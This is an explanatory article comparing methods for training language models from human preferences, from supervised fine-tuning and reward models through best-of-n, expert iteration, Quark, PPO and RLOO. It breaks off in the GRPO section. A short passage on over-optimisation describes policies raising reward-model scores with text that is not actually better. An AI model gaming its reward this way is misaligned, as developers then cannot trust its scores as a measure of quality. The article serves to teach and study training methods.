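# Learning from human feedback in instruction-following language models: PPO, best-of-n sampling and expert iteration compared

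## The problem: improving a model that already follows instructions

Learning from human feedback is a stage of training in which people compare a language model's answers and developers use the comparisons to improve its later answers. Researchers first developed the technique on simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to summarising text. In 2022 OpenAI extended it to a broad range of written requests, producing the InstructGPT models described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI trained a model on example answers, trained a second model to score answers as people would, and then adjusted the first model so that its answers scored higher. Many algorithms can do the last step, but some work better than others.

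### Supervised fine-tuning

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It writes by drawing one token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In an example from the textbook chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. An instruction-following model answers that the capital is Paris.

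Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns the first kind of model into the second. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. For a prompt x and an example answer y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training minimises

loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This is the pretraining loss, except that it counts only the answer's tokens, so the model does not learn to predict the user's questions. An average loss of 2.3 per token means a probability of about 0.1 on the correct token, and a loss of 1.8 means about 0.165 (*The Craft of Post-Training*, No Starch Press, 2026). InstructGPT's SFT stage used about 13,000 prompts, with answers from about 40 contractors. Developers now use far more, often around a million, and much of the text comes from other models.

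No amount of data fully removes one limitation of SFT, which is that its loss measures how closely the model reproduces one particular wording. A harmless synonym can raise the loss as much as a wrong date. Ouyang and colleagues saw a gap between loss and quality when they trained for sixteen passes through the data. The loss on held-out examples stopped improving after the first pass, but further passes still raised human ratings. The training examples also contain only good answers, so the model can't learn from them which of its own habits to drop.

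### From judgements to scores

Human judgement of the model's own answers can supply what the examples lack. Most everyday requests have no answer key. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes test instructions to write a speech by Martin Luther King as a hit rap song and to say what would have happened if Turing had not cracked the Enigma code. Few people could write an excellent answer to either, and people marking answers out of ten would use the scale differently. It is easier to say which of two answers is better. The basic unit of data is therefore the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label for the one the judge preferred.

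OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the contractors produced more comparisons for the time they spent reading. But the labels are noisy. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 73% of the time, and a separate group of contractors agreed 77% of the time. In AlpacaFarm, a single crowdworker agreed with the majority of three others 66% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

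A few tens of thousands of pairs cannot cover every answer a model might give. Developers therefore usually fit a reward model, which gives any answer to any prompt a numerical score r. It is typically a copy of the SFT model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors from the results of their matches:

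P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, a judge has a 50% chance of preferring either one. The chance of preferring the higher-scoring answer rises to 73% with a score gap of 1 and 88% with a gap of 2. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible under the reward model by minimising −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all pairs. A pair contributes a loss of 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower, and the correction is stronger in the second case. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

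The formula uses only differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. As Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing by itself. OpenAI shifted its scores so that the contractors' example answers averaged zero.

The formula also makes assumptions about people's preferences. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example: if judges prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7, then under Bradley-Terry they must prefer A to C with probability 0.778, because the odds multiply (1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5 to 1). Real judges may not fit this pattern. Someone may like A for its brevity and C for its detail, and different people may weigh brevity and detail differently.

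Sparse data is another difficulty. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with a public contest between chatbots, in which 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times. In a typical preference dataset, each answer is compared with only one other, once. The reward model therefore cannot score an answer by its record of wins and has to infer the score from features the answer shares with others. This works to a degree. When OpenAI trained reward models on labels from some of its contractors and tested them on the rest, the models predicted 69.6% of choices correctly, against 72.4% for the contractors whose labels they had seen.

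Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model does not need perfect scores to find good answers, as long as it ranks answers correctly. This holds for a method that only picks the top-scoring answer. A method that balances reward against another quantity, as the usual training objective does, also depends on how far apart the scores are.

### Reward, and the cost of moving away

In reinforcement learning, the system being trained is called a policy. Here the policy is the language model, treated as a probability distribution π(y | x) over whole answers y to a prompt x. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A policy will normally give different answers if sampled twice on the same prompt, and the sampling temperature controls how different they tend to be. At temperature 1, the model draws tokens with the probabilities it has computed. Lower temperatures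 favour the likelier tokens. For example, if two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.7 changes these to 88% and 12%. Dubois and colleagues used 0.7 for most of their models, but 1.0 when they drew many answers to keep the best, because picking the best helps little if the answers are nearly identical.

It also matters which policy generated the training answers. On-policy data consists of answers sampled from the current policy. The glossary *Definitions & Background* notes that work on preference training often uses the term more loosely, for answers sampled from the SFT model before any preference training. The two meanings match only at the start of preference training. A pair of answers from the SFT model shows what that model does well and badly, but after a few hundred updates the policy may no longer generate anything like either of them.

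Raising the reward without limit would be a mistake, because the reward model is only an estimate based on people's choices among a limited set of answers. A policy that moves far from those answers can produce text whose high score doesn't reflect its quality. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters as typical symptoms. Quality can also decline long before the text turns to nonsense. Pushing the score past the point where true quality begins to fall is called over-optimisation.

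The usual safeguard is a charge for moving away from the SFT model. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_SFT) = average of log [π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)], over answers y drawn from π

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the SFT model splits its probability evenly between two possible answers and training moves the split to 90–10, the divergence is 0.37. It grows most when the policy favors answers that the SFT model would hardly ever give. If an answer's probability rises from one in a thousand to one in two, the logarithm of the ratio is 6.2. There are too many possible texts to compute the divergence exactly, but it is an average over the policy's own answers, so developers estimate it by sampling some and comparing the probabilities that the two models assign to them.

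With this the objective can be stated. Training looks for the policy that maximises

average reward r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT)

The number β sets how heavily the policy is penalized for moving away from where it began, so a smaller β leaves it freer to increase its reward. Lambert describes the set-up as a one-step problem: the policy receives a prompt and gives a complete answer, the answer receives one score, and the episode ends.

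The best possible policy under this objective has a known form. It gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_SFT(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

The formula reweights the SFT model's answers by their scores. If one answer scores a point higher than another, its odds against the other are multiplied by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1, so a smaller β also amplifies errors in the reward model. Turning the formula into an actual model is hard because the weights must sum to one over all possible answers, and there are far too many to list. Some algorithms optimize this objective directly, and others replace it with something that takes less compute and may produce a similar model.

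The KL divergence is not symmetric, so its direction matters. SFT also minimises a KL divergence, but one averaged over the example answers. This penalises the model for giving low probability to any example, which pushes it to cover everything in the data. The reinforcement-learning objective averages over the policy's own answers, so it penalises the policy for what it generates and allows it to settle on one good way of answering while neglecting others.

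### Which algorithm gains most?

A fair comparison needs a measure that no algorithm optimises directly. The standard choice is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to that of a fixed reference model. The average score from the reward model is unsuitable because a policy can raise it by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Zhang and Ranganath justify the win rate theoretically from two requirements. An evaluation must follow the judge's preferences when there is only one prompt and one answer on each side, and it must weight every answer by how often the model gives it. They prove that only the win rate, or a version that first rescales the preference probabilities without changing their order, meets both requirements. Average reward meets them only if the judges' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

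A win rate depends on the reference model. OpenAI compared its models with its own largest SFT model, while Dubois and colleagues used Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time, so the two studies' win rates cannot be compared directly. The AlpacaFarm test has 805 instructions, which gives a win rate near 50% a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. A one-point gap between two algorithms is therefore no evidence that either is better.

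Given the same SFT model and the same preference pairs, which algorithm raises the win rate most? The candidates range from further fine-tuning on the preferred answers to reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Most had succeeded on other tasks before anyone tried them on open-ended instructions, but Dubois and colleagues reported that several that had worked on simpler tasks fell short on open-ended instructions.

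An algorithm's results on sentiment control or mathematics might not carry over to open-ended instructions. In sentiment control, where the aim is to make text more positive or negative, a classifier scores a single property, and the model's ordinary output already contains plenty of clear examples to imitate. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, so an answer that passes is nearly always worth learning from. Open-ended instructions offer neither advantage. Quality depends on many properties, the labels are noisy, and the preferred answer in a pair is only the better of two that the model could already write. If quality were a simple ranking and the judge never erred, the better of two random answers would stand on average at the 67th percentile of the model's own output. With a judge who is right three times in four, the preferred answer would stand at the 58th, so an algorithm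 that copies preferred answers has little to gain from them.

The most direct evidence comes from controlled experiments on instruction following, which hold the model and data fixed, but each covers only a few model sizes and datasets. Experiments on other tasks can show whether a method works at all and under what conditions. Theory and ablations (experiments that remove one ingredient at a time) can explain why methods differ, though a theorem may assume more data or better optimisation than anyone has. Checks on measurement test whether a higher win rate reflects better answers or just longer ones. Developers' reports show which methods they choose for their products, but seldom include the comparisons that would justify those choices.

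## Methods that select or label good answers and imitate them

The SFT loss raises the probability of whatever text is in the training data. Developers can therefore use preferences with the same loss by training on better answers, which the model itself can generate. Expert iteration, FeedME, reward conditioning and Quark are versions of this idea. Best-of-n sampling skips the training and picks a good answer each time someone uses the model.

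### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling needs an SFT model and a reward model. For each request:

1. Draw n answers from the SFT model.
2. Score each answer with the reward model.
3. Return the answer with the highest score and discard the rest.

Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged, so only the reward model needs training. Each request, however, takes n times the usual sampling. Dubois and colleagues set n to 1,024 by default but found that the best value was around 16. A larger n provides more good answers to choose from, but also more answers that the reward model scores too highly.

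The method has several early sources. Dubois and colleagues cite work from 2020 on summarising text. In *RAFT* (2023), Dong, Xiong and colleagues credit two projects from 2021: WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web, and Cobbe and colleagues' study of school mathematics problems. According to Lambert, companies often apply related techniques in the "Pro" tiers of their chat products, which use extra compute on each query.

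Math problems have final answers that can be compared, which allows a refinement of best-of-n sampling. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, drew 96 solutions to each problem and used a reward model to estimate the probability that each was correct. They added up these probabilities for each distinct final answer, chose the answer with the largest total, and returned the best-scoring solution that reached it. Several fairly good solutions that agree can therefore beat a single solution with an unusually high score. This lowered the error rate by about one percentage point compared with taking the top-scoring solution. Open-ended instructions, such as requests for a poem or a travel plan, have no final answer by which to group responses, so selection depends on the top score alone.

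### Expert iteration

Sixteen answers per request is a lot to pay if a model has many users. Expert iteration pays for the extra answers once, during training:

1. Draw n answers to each training prompt from the current model.
2. Select the good ones with a reward model or a checker.
3. Fine-tune on the selected answers with the ordinary SFT loss.
4. Stop, or return to step 1 with the new model.

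Dubois and colleagues ran a single round of expert iteration. They sampled 16 answers to each of 20,000 instructions, used the reward model to pick the best answer to each, and fine-tuned the SFT model on those 20,000 answers. The instructions needed no new human labels. Sampling took about four hours on a machine with eight A100 processors, and fine-tuning took less than one hour. The round used 320,000 sampled answers in all. Best-of-16 sampling generates 15 extra answers per request, so its extra answers exceed that total after about 21,000 requests. From then on, expert iteration needs fewer sampled answers overall, but the saving is worthwhile only if the fine-tuned model's single answer is nearly as good as the best of 16.

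The name "expert iteration" comes from game playing. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, trained a program to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with stones. Their "expert" was a tree search, which simulates thousands of continuations before each move. Their "apprentice" was a neural network that picks a move without looking ahead. In each round, the apprentice played against itself to produce positions, the search found a strong move in each position, and a new network learned to predict those moves. The new network then guided the next search towards promising moves. A search with a trained network won 97% of its games against the same search without one, whereas doubling the number of simulations instead gave a win rate of only 56%. The final program beat MoHex 1.0, a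 former champion at the Computer Olympiad.

Language-model versions of expert iteration usually replace the tree search with best-of-n sampling. This is a weaker expert because it can only pick from n answers sampled from the model, while a tree search can discover moves that the network would hardly ever choose.

Copying only the winning answer, as best-of-n fine-tuning does, also discards information, because an answer that narrowly won counts as much as one that won easily. Anthony and colleagues trained one network on the single move the search chose and another on how often the search had explored each move. The two networks predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the second was 50 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to an expected score of about 57% against the first. Exploration counts show when two moves were nearly tied, so training can focus on the decisions that matter.

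### Proofs and mathematics: selection with a checker

Expert iteration moved from games to language models through mathematics, where a program can select the good answers. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, applied it to proofs in Lean, software that checks every step of a proof. Their model proposed steps, a search assembled them, and Lean accepted or rejected the result. In each round they retrained the same base model on all the proofs found so far. Over eight rounds, the share of unseen library theorems that the model proved in one attempt rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. With equal compute, alternating search and training proved far more theorems than search alone. Goals that the search visited but never proved were used only to help train an estimate of which goals were worth pursuing. *Prover Agent* (2025) describes reinforcement learning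 and expert iteration with a formal verifier as two complementary mechanisms in a later line of theorem provers.

Most reasoning is in ordinary language, where a program can check the final answer but not the steps. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave a model a few worked examples and asked it to reason through thousands of questions. They kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process with the new model. They tested the method on arithmetic, commonsense questions and school mathematics. On the commonsense questions, a model with 6 billion parameters reached 72.5%, against 73.0% for a model 30 times larger trained to answer directly.

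Zelikman and colleagues explain how this relates to reinforcement learning. To raise the average reward, an update should follow

average of r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x), over answers y drawn from π

where ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in the model's parameters that makes answer y more likely. If r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, wrong answers drop out of the average, and what remains is SFT on the correct ones. The same formula exposes a weakness. A problem that the model never solves contributes nothing, so progress stops once the model has learned from everything within its reach. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added "rationalization". They showed the model the correct answer to a problem it had failed, asked for reasoning that led there, and trained on that reasoning as if the model had found it unaided.

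In preliminary experiments for *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) found that giving the model hints led to many more solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. Such solutions also occur without hints. When Uesato and colleagues selected training solutions by final answer alone, 12.4% of the resulting model's solutions with correct final answers contained a wrong step, compared with 5.5% when a reward model selected the training solutions. Both numbers are rough because annotators often disagreed about what counted as a mistake.

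### Which answers to keep, and where to start the next round

Lambert calls this family of methods rejection sampling and describes it as among the most widely used but least documented in preference training. Developers typically sample 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt at a temperature between 0.7 and 1.0. They must also choose a selection rule and a starting point for each round, and the published versions differ on both.

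One selection rule keeps the best answer to each prompt, and another keeps the highest-scoring answers across all prompts. Lambert illustrates the difference with five prompts and four answers to each. The first rule keeps the best answer to the fifth prompt, although it scores only 0.6. The second keeps no answer to that prompt but keeps two answers to the third, with scores of 0.9 and 0.7.

The second rule, keeping the highest-scoring answers overall, relies on scores being comparable across prompts. A Bradley-Terry reward model learns only from score differences between answers to the same prompt, so training doesn't ensure that an answer scoring 0.9 on one prompt is better than an answer scoring 0.6 on another. The rule may therefore favour certain kinds of prompt over good answers. A checker avoids this problem because "correct" means the same thing for every prompt.

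Dong and colleagues' method, RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), draws K answers to each prompt in a batch, fine-tunes the current model on the highest-scoring answer to each, and repeats with new batches until the reward stops rising. RAFT uses only the order of the scores, so the scale of the reward doesn't matter. Developers can add a KL penalty by subtracting β · log [π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)] from each score before ranking. Dong and colleagues tested RAFT on LLaMA-7B, with a dataset of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, and on models that generate images. They stress that RAFT needs little memory, because sampling, scoring and training happen separately and a computer needs to hold only one model at a time, whereas PPO typically needs four.

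*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) instead used a score threshold to select training examples for machine translation. In a "Grow" step, the model generated many translations, which a learned reward model scored. Several "Improve" steps then fine-tuned the model on the translations above a threshold, which rose from step to step through values such as 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. Sampling took the most compute, and this schedule used each batch of samples several times. On a German–English test, the average reward on a scale of 0 to 100 was 70.9 for supervised training, 77.8 after one Grow step and four Improve steps, and 83.1 after a second Grow step and three more Improve steps. Because the same reward model had also selected the training data, human ratings are better evidence than these scores. The human ratings also favoured ReST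 over supervised training.

RAFT and ReST continue training the latest model in each round, so gains accumulate, but so do errors and drift. To counter the errors and drift, Gulcehre and colleagues kept the original human translations in the training data and lowered the learning rate at each step. STaR instead fine-tunes the original model in every round, using answers generated by the previous round's model.

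Singh and colleagues used a simplified version of ReST for mathematics and programming to compare restarting from the base model each round with continuing from the latest model. Restarting gave similar results on the trained task and much better results on other tasks. The gains from each round shrank after the first couple, possibly because the model was overfitting to a small set of problems (7,500 in mathematics and 2,342 in programming).

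They also derived what one round aims at. The ideal new model gives each answer a probability proportional to

r(x, y) · π_old(y | x)

where π_old is the model that produced the samples. With a reward of 0 or 1, this removes the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their old proportions. If the old model solved a problem one time in five, every correct solution becomes five times as likely. The sampling model stays fixed while the new one trains. PPO, by contrast, keeps drawing new answers as the policy changes, which costs more when the model is large.

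### Binary FeedME

The cheapest way to use preference pairs is to skip the reward model altogether. FeedME came from OpenAI, which fine-tuned models on those of their own answers that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Dubois and colleagues adapted it to pairs as Binary FeedME:

1. Draw two answers to each prompt from the SFT model and have a judge choose the better one.
2. Discard the other answer.
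3. Fine-tune the SFT model on the chosen answers with the ordinary SFT loss.

This takes less than an hour for 10,000 pairs on the same eight processors. It requires no sampling beyond the two answers per prompt that the judge already needed.

Binary FeedME counts the preferred answer in each pair as good, even when both are bad, whereas requiring a rating of 7 out of 7 excludes prompts for which the model wrote nothing good. In one example from the guidelines that Dubois and colleagues gave their crowdworkers, the instruction is to replace the first verb of "I love surfing" with a synonym. One answer is "I hate surfing" and the other is a fragment about going surfing tomorrow. Crowdworkers are told to prefer the first because it at least changes the verb, so Binary FeedME would train the model to write it. The method also ignores how strong each preference was. The roughly 18% of crowdworkers'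 choices marked only "slightly better" counted as much as the rest.

Even with a perfect judge, the method can change the model only a little. An answer enters the training data only if it was one of the two sampled, so if a model matched this data exactly, no answer would be more than twice as likely as it was originally.

### Binary reward conditioning

Binary FeedME throws away half of the answers that the judge read. Binary reward conditioning keeps them and labels them:

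1. Put a "good" token in front of each prompt with its preferred answer.
2. Put a "bad" token in front of the same prompt with the other answer.
3. Fine-tune the SFT model on both sets with the ordinary SFT loss.
4. When someone uses the model, put the "good" token in front of the request.

For a prompt x with preferred answer y₊ and rejected answer y₋, the loss is

−log π(y₊ | good, x) − log π(y₋ | bad, x)

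The training set is twice the size of Binary FeedME's, but the method still needs no reward model or further sampling. The idea comes from controllable text generation. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) traces it to control codes, which earlier researchers placed in front of a text to set its style or content, and to the Decision Transformer (2021), which takes the desired reward as an input and predicts actions to match.

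The second term of this method's loss makes bad answers more likely after the "bad" token, but no term makes them less likely after the "good" token. Binary FeedME trains on the same answers that follow the "good" token here, so with unlimited data the two methods would produce the same model. Any advantage from including bad answers must therefore come from contrast, because seeing both kinds may help the model learn the difference from fewer examples. Noisy labels weaken that contrast. If the judge is right three times in four, a quarter of the "good" tokens precede the worse answer.

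### Quark

Quark extends reward conditioning from two labels to several and from one round to many. Lu and colleagues devised it to rid language models of unwanted habits:

1. Draw answers from the starting model, score them with a reward function and store them in a pool.
2. Sort the pool by reward and divide it into K equal bins, each with its own reward token.
3. Fine-tune on answers from all the bins, with the matching token in front of each, while a KL penalty holds the model near the original.
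4. Draw new answers with the top bin's token in front of the prompt, add them to the pool and return to step 2.

Training maximises, on average over the bins,

log π(y | x, token) − β · Σₜ KL(π₀ ‖ π)

where π₀ is the original model and the sum adds up the divergence between the two models' predictions at each token of y. This KL divergence runs in the opposite direction to the one in the usual reinforcement-learning objective, so the penalty helps to preserve variety. The two models' predictions also give the divergence at each token exactly, without an estimate from samples.

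Lu and colleagues tested Quark with GPT-2 on toxicity, sentiment and repetition. In the toxicity test, a commercial classifier supplied the reward, K was 5, and the models wrote 25 continuations of each prompt. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 52% to 3.5%, slightly below PPO's 4.4%. It fell only to 18.3% when they drew every new answer from the original model instead of the one being trained.

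Training on the top bin alone, without the lower ones, cut the toxic share further, to 1.4%, but made the text much more uniform. The number of distinct two-word sequences, relative to length, dropped from 0.79 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues suspected overfitting to a small set of high-scoring texts.

Dubois and colleagues nevertheless used only the top bin when they applied Quark to instructions, because they found that extra bins slowed the rise in reward. They also emptied the pool after each batch of 512 answers, because a growing pool took longer and longer to sort. With these changes, Quark no longer learns from bad answers and closely resembles expert iteration with many short rounds and a KL penalty. It also selects answers by comparing their rewards across prompts. This is reasonable for toxicity, where one classifier measures the same property in every text, but riskier with a reward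 model trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

### Properties compared

None of the four training methods has a negative gradient, the part of an update that directly lowers the probability of bad answers. Bad answers become less likely only because good answers become more likely and probabilities must sum to one.

| Method | Who or what judges the answers | Trains on bad answers? | Samples afresh from the improving policy? | Main cost |
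|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling | Reward model | No training | No | n answers for every request |
| Expert iteration, one round | Reward model or checker | No | No | n answers per training prompt |
| Expert iteration, several rounds (RAFT, ReST, STaR) | Reward model or checker | No | Yes, each round | New answers and fine-tuning each round |
| Binary FeedME | Judge's choice in each pair | No | No | Fine-tuning on one answer per pair |
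| Binary reward conditioning | Judge's choice in each pair | Yes, after a "bad" token | No | Fine-tuning on both answers |
| Quark, original version | Reward function | Yes, after lower-reward tokens | Yes | Repeated sampling, sorting and fine-tuning |
| Quark, top bin only | Reward model | No | Yes | Repeated sampling and fine-tuning |

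## Methods that raise good answers and lower bad ones

Unlike imitation, REINFORCE, PPO, RLOO, GRPO and DPO all have a negative gradient. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a model for mathematics, writes SFT, PPO, DPO and several other methods in one common form. Each update is a weighted sum, over the training answers, of ∇ log π(y | x), the change that makes answer y more likely. Every weight is 1 in SFT, but in the methods below a weight can be negative, which makes the answer less likely.

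### The policy gradient

For a prompt x, the policy's average reward is a sum over every possible answer:

J = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y)

Training needs the gradient of J, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises J fastest. The parameters affect the probabilities but not the rewards, so

∇J = Σ ∇π(y | x) · r(x, y)

There are far too many answers to compute this sum. Sampling doesn't help yet either, because ∇π is not a probability distribution and nobody can draw answers from it. Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, of a course on post-training, gets round this with the rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇ log π = ∇π / π. It follows that ∇π = π · ∇ log π, and therefore

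∇J = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

This is an average over answers drawn from π, which sampling can estimate. It is the same formula that Zelikman and colleagues used to connect STaR with reinforcement learning. The simplest algorithm built on it is REINFORCE, from 1992:

1. Draw answers from the current policy.
2. Score each answer.
3. Change the log-probability of each answer in proportion to its score.
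4. Discard the answers and return to step 1 with the new policy.

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so every token in the answer gets the same weight. As in RAFT, the KL penalty is subtracted from the score, and R denotes the result.

### From reward to advantage

The zero point of the scores is arbitrary, so they may all be positive. REINFORCE then raises the probability of every answer it samples, including the bad ones. The update is still correct on average, because better answers get larger increases, but an update based on a single sample can be wrong.

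Suppose a policy has only two answers, A and B, each with probability 0.5, and a single parameter that shifts probability from one to the other. A scores 10 and B scores 9. Drawing A moves the parameter 5 units towards A, and drawing B moves it 4.5 units towards B. The average move is 0.25 towards A, but each draw differs from that average by 4.75, which is 19 times as large. Subtracting 9.5 from both scores gives A a weight of 0.5 and B a weight of −0.5. Drawing A then moves the parameter 0.25 towards A, and so does drawing B, because the negative weight lowers B's probability. The average move is unchanged, but individual moves no longer vary.

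The number subtracted is a baseline, and the score minus the baseline is the advantage. Subtracting a baseline is safe because the average of ∇ log π over the policy's own answers is zero:

Σ π · ∇ log π = Σ ∇π = ∇ Σ π = ∇ 1 = 0

Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the sampled answer leaves the average gradient unchanged. Answers with rewards above the baseline become more likely and those with rewards below it become less likely, which is where the negative gradient comes from.

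*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes a baseline that takes little compute, the running average of all rewards so far. It ignores the difficulty of the prompt, so an excellent answer to a hard prompt may fall below the average and get a negative weight. A baseline that estimates the policy's usual score on each prompt reduces noise more. PPO trains a second model to make that estimate, while RLOO and GRPO compute it from other answers to the same prompt.

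### PPO: value model, ratio and clipping

In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) at OpenAI developed PPO for simulated robots and Atari games. REINFORCE uses each batch of samples for one update, then discards it. Schulman and colleagues wanted to make several updates from each batch, but after the first update, the policy is no longer the one that produced the samples. They found that repeated plain gradient steps on the same data often ruined the policy by changing it too much.

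PPO for language models treats each token as a separate decision. The value model V takes the prompt and the tokens so far, s_t, and predicts the total reward still to come. Each token pays its share of the KL penalty, and the last token also receives the reward model's score. If R_t is the reward at token t, the change in prospects that the token brings is

δ_t = R_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Generalized advantage estimation combines this with the changes that follow:

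A_t = δ_t + λ · δ_{t+1} + λ² · δ_{t+2} + …

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the advantage estimate depends on the value model. For example, an answer might have three tokens, a final reward of 1 and no KL penalty. If the value model predicts 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 before each token in turn, the drop from 0.8 to 0.2 suggests that the second token made the answer worse. With λ = 0, that token's advantage is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and PPO makes it less likely. With λ = 1, its advantage is the final reward minus the prediction, 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and PPO makes it more likely. A low λ makes the estimate less noisy and credits individual tokens more precisely, but it also passes on the value model's errors.

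Ahmadian and colleagues found that reward fell steadily as they lowered λ from 1 to 0 in tests on language models. They argue that noise is a smaller problem here than in robotics because an SFT model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens. Dubois and colleagues also used λ = 1, so their value model only supplies the baseline.

To reuse a batch, PPO compares the current policy with π_old, the policy that generated it:

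ratio_t = π(y_t | s_t) / π_old(y_t | s_t)

The ratio corrects for the fact that the current policy would have chosen the token more or less often. PPO then maximises the average, over all tokens, of

min( ratio_t · A_t, clip(ratio_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t )

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. With ε = 0.2, consider a token that had a probability of 10% when the policy generated it. The gradient raises this probability to at most 12% if the token's advantage is positive, or lowers it to at least 8% if the advantage is negative, and then vanishes. Because the objective takes a minimum, the gradient can still correct a token that has moved the wrong way, such as one with a positive advantage that has dropped to 7%. Clipping removes the incentive to move past these limits, but the probability can still cross them because updates aimed at other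 tokens change the same parameters. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation, which takes little compute, to an explicit limit on each policy change.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. Replacing clipping with a KL penalty on each update gave at most 0.74. Language models seem to need clipping much less. Ahmadian and colleagues found that it was active less than 5% of the time and that removing it slightly improved their results. Their policies started from a capable model and changed slowly, whereas a robot controller starts from random behaviour.

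PPO resets π_old to the current policy with every batch, so clipping limits each step, but many small steps can still add up to a large change. PPO therefore still needs the KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the fixed SFT model.

The whole procedure is as follows:

1. Draw answers to a batch of prompts from the current policy.
2. Score the answers with the reward model and charge each token its KL penalty.
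3. Use the value model to compute an advantage for every token.
4. Take several gradient steps on the batch, improving the policy with the clipped objective and the value model by reducing its squared prediction error.
5. Discard the batch and return to step 1.

This takes four models:

| Model | What it does | Does PPO change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Generates the answers | Yes |
| Value model | Predicts the reward still to come | Yes |
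| SFT model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | No |
| Reward model | Scores finished answers | No |

If PPO's four models each have 7 billion parameters stored in two bytes, the weights alone fill 56 gigabytes, and the two models being trained need several times their own size in extra memory for gradients and optimiser data. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained summarising models on machines with eight H100 processors in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024). For their largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, they had to move the SFT and reward models to ordinary computer memory.

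### RLOO and GRPO: other answers as the baseline

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) dispenses with the value model. It draws k answers to each prompt and compares each one with the average of the others:

A_i = R_i − (average of the other k − 1 scores)

The baseline for an answer leaves out that answer's own score, so it adds no bias. It also adjusts to the prompt's difficulty, because all k answers to a hard prompt tend to score low. However, each prompt needs several samples. With k = 2, RLOO raises the better answer and lowers the worse one by the same weight, the gap between their scores, so each prompt yields something like a fresh preference pair.

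Ahmadian and colleagues took RLOO from a 2019 paper and applied it to preference training. They treat the whole answer as one decision, so a good sentence in a poor answer becomes less likely along with the rest. PPO could in principle treat that sentence differently, but the reward model gives only one score per answer, so the value model must learn from many examples which tokens deserve the credit. Ahmadian and colleagues tested two versions of REINFORCE to see how much is lost without this finer credit. On a summarising task, the version that treated each answer as one decision won 70.7% of comparisons, and the version that treated each token separately, using a value model, won 70.4%. On two dialogue set-ups, the whole-answer version was ahead by 1.5 and 3 percentage points. The two versions also used different baselines, so the gaps do not isolate the effect of token-level credit, but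 they give no sign that it helped.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath*. GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clipping but computes the advantage from a group of answers to the same prompt:

A_i = (R_i − group average) / (group standard deviation)

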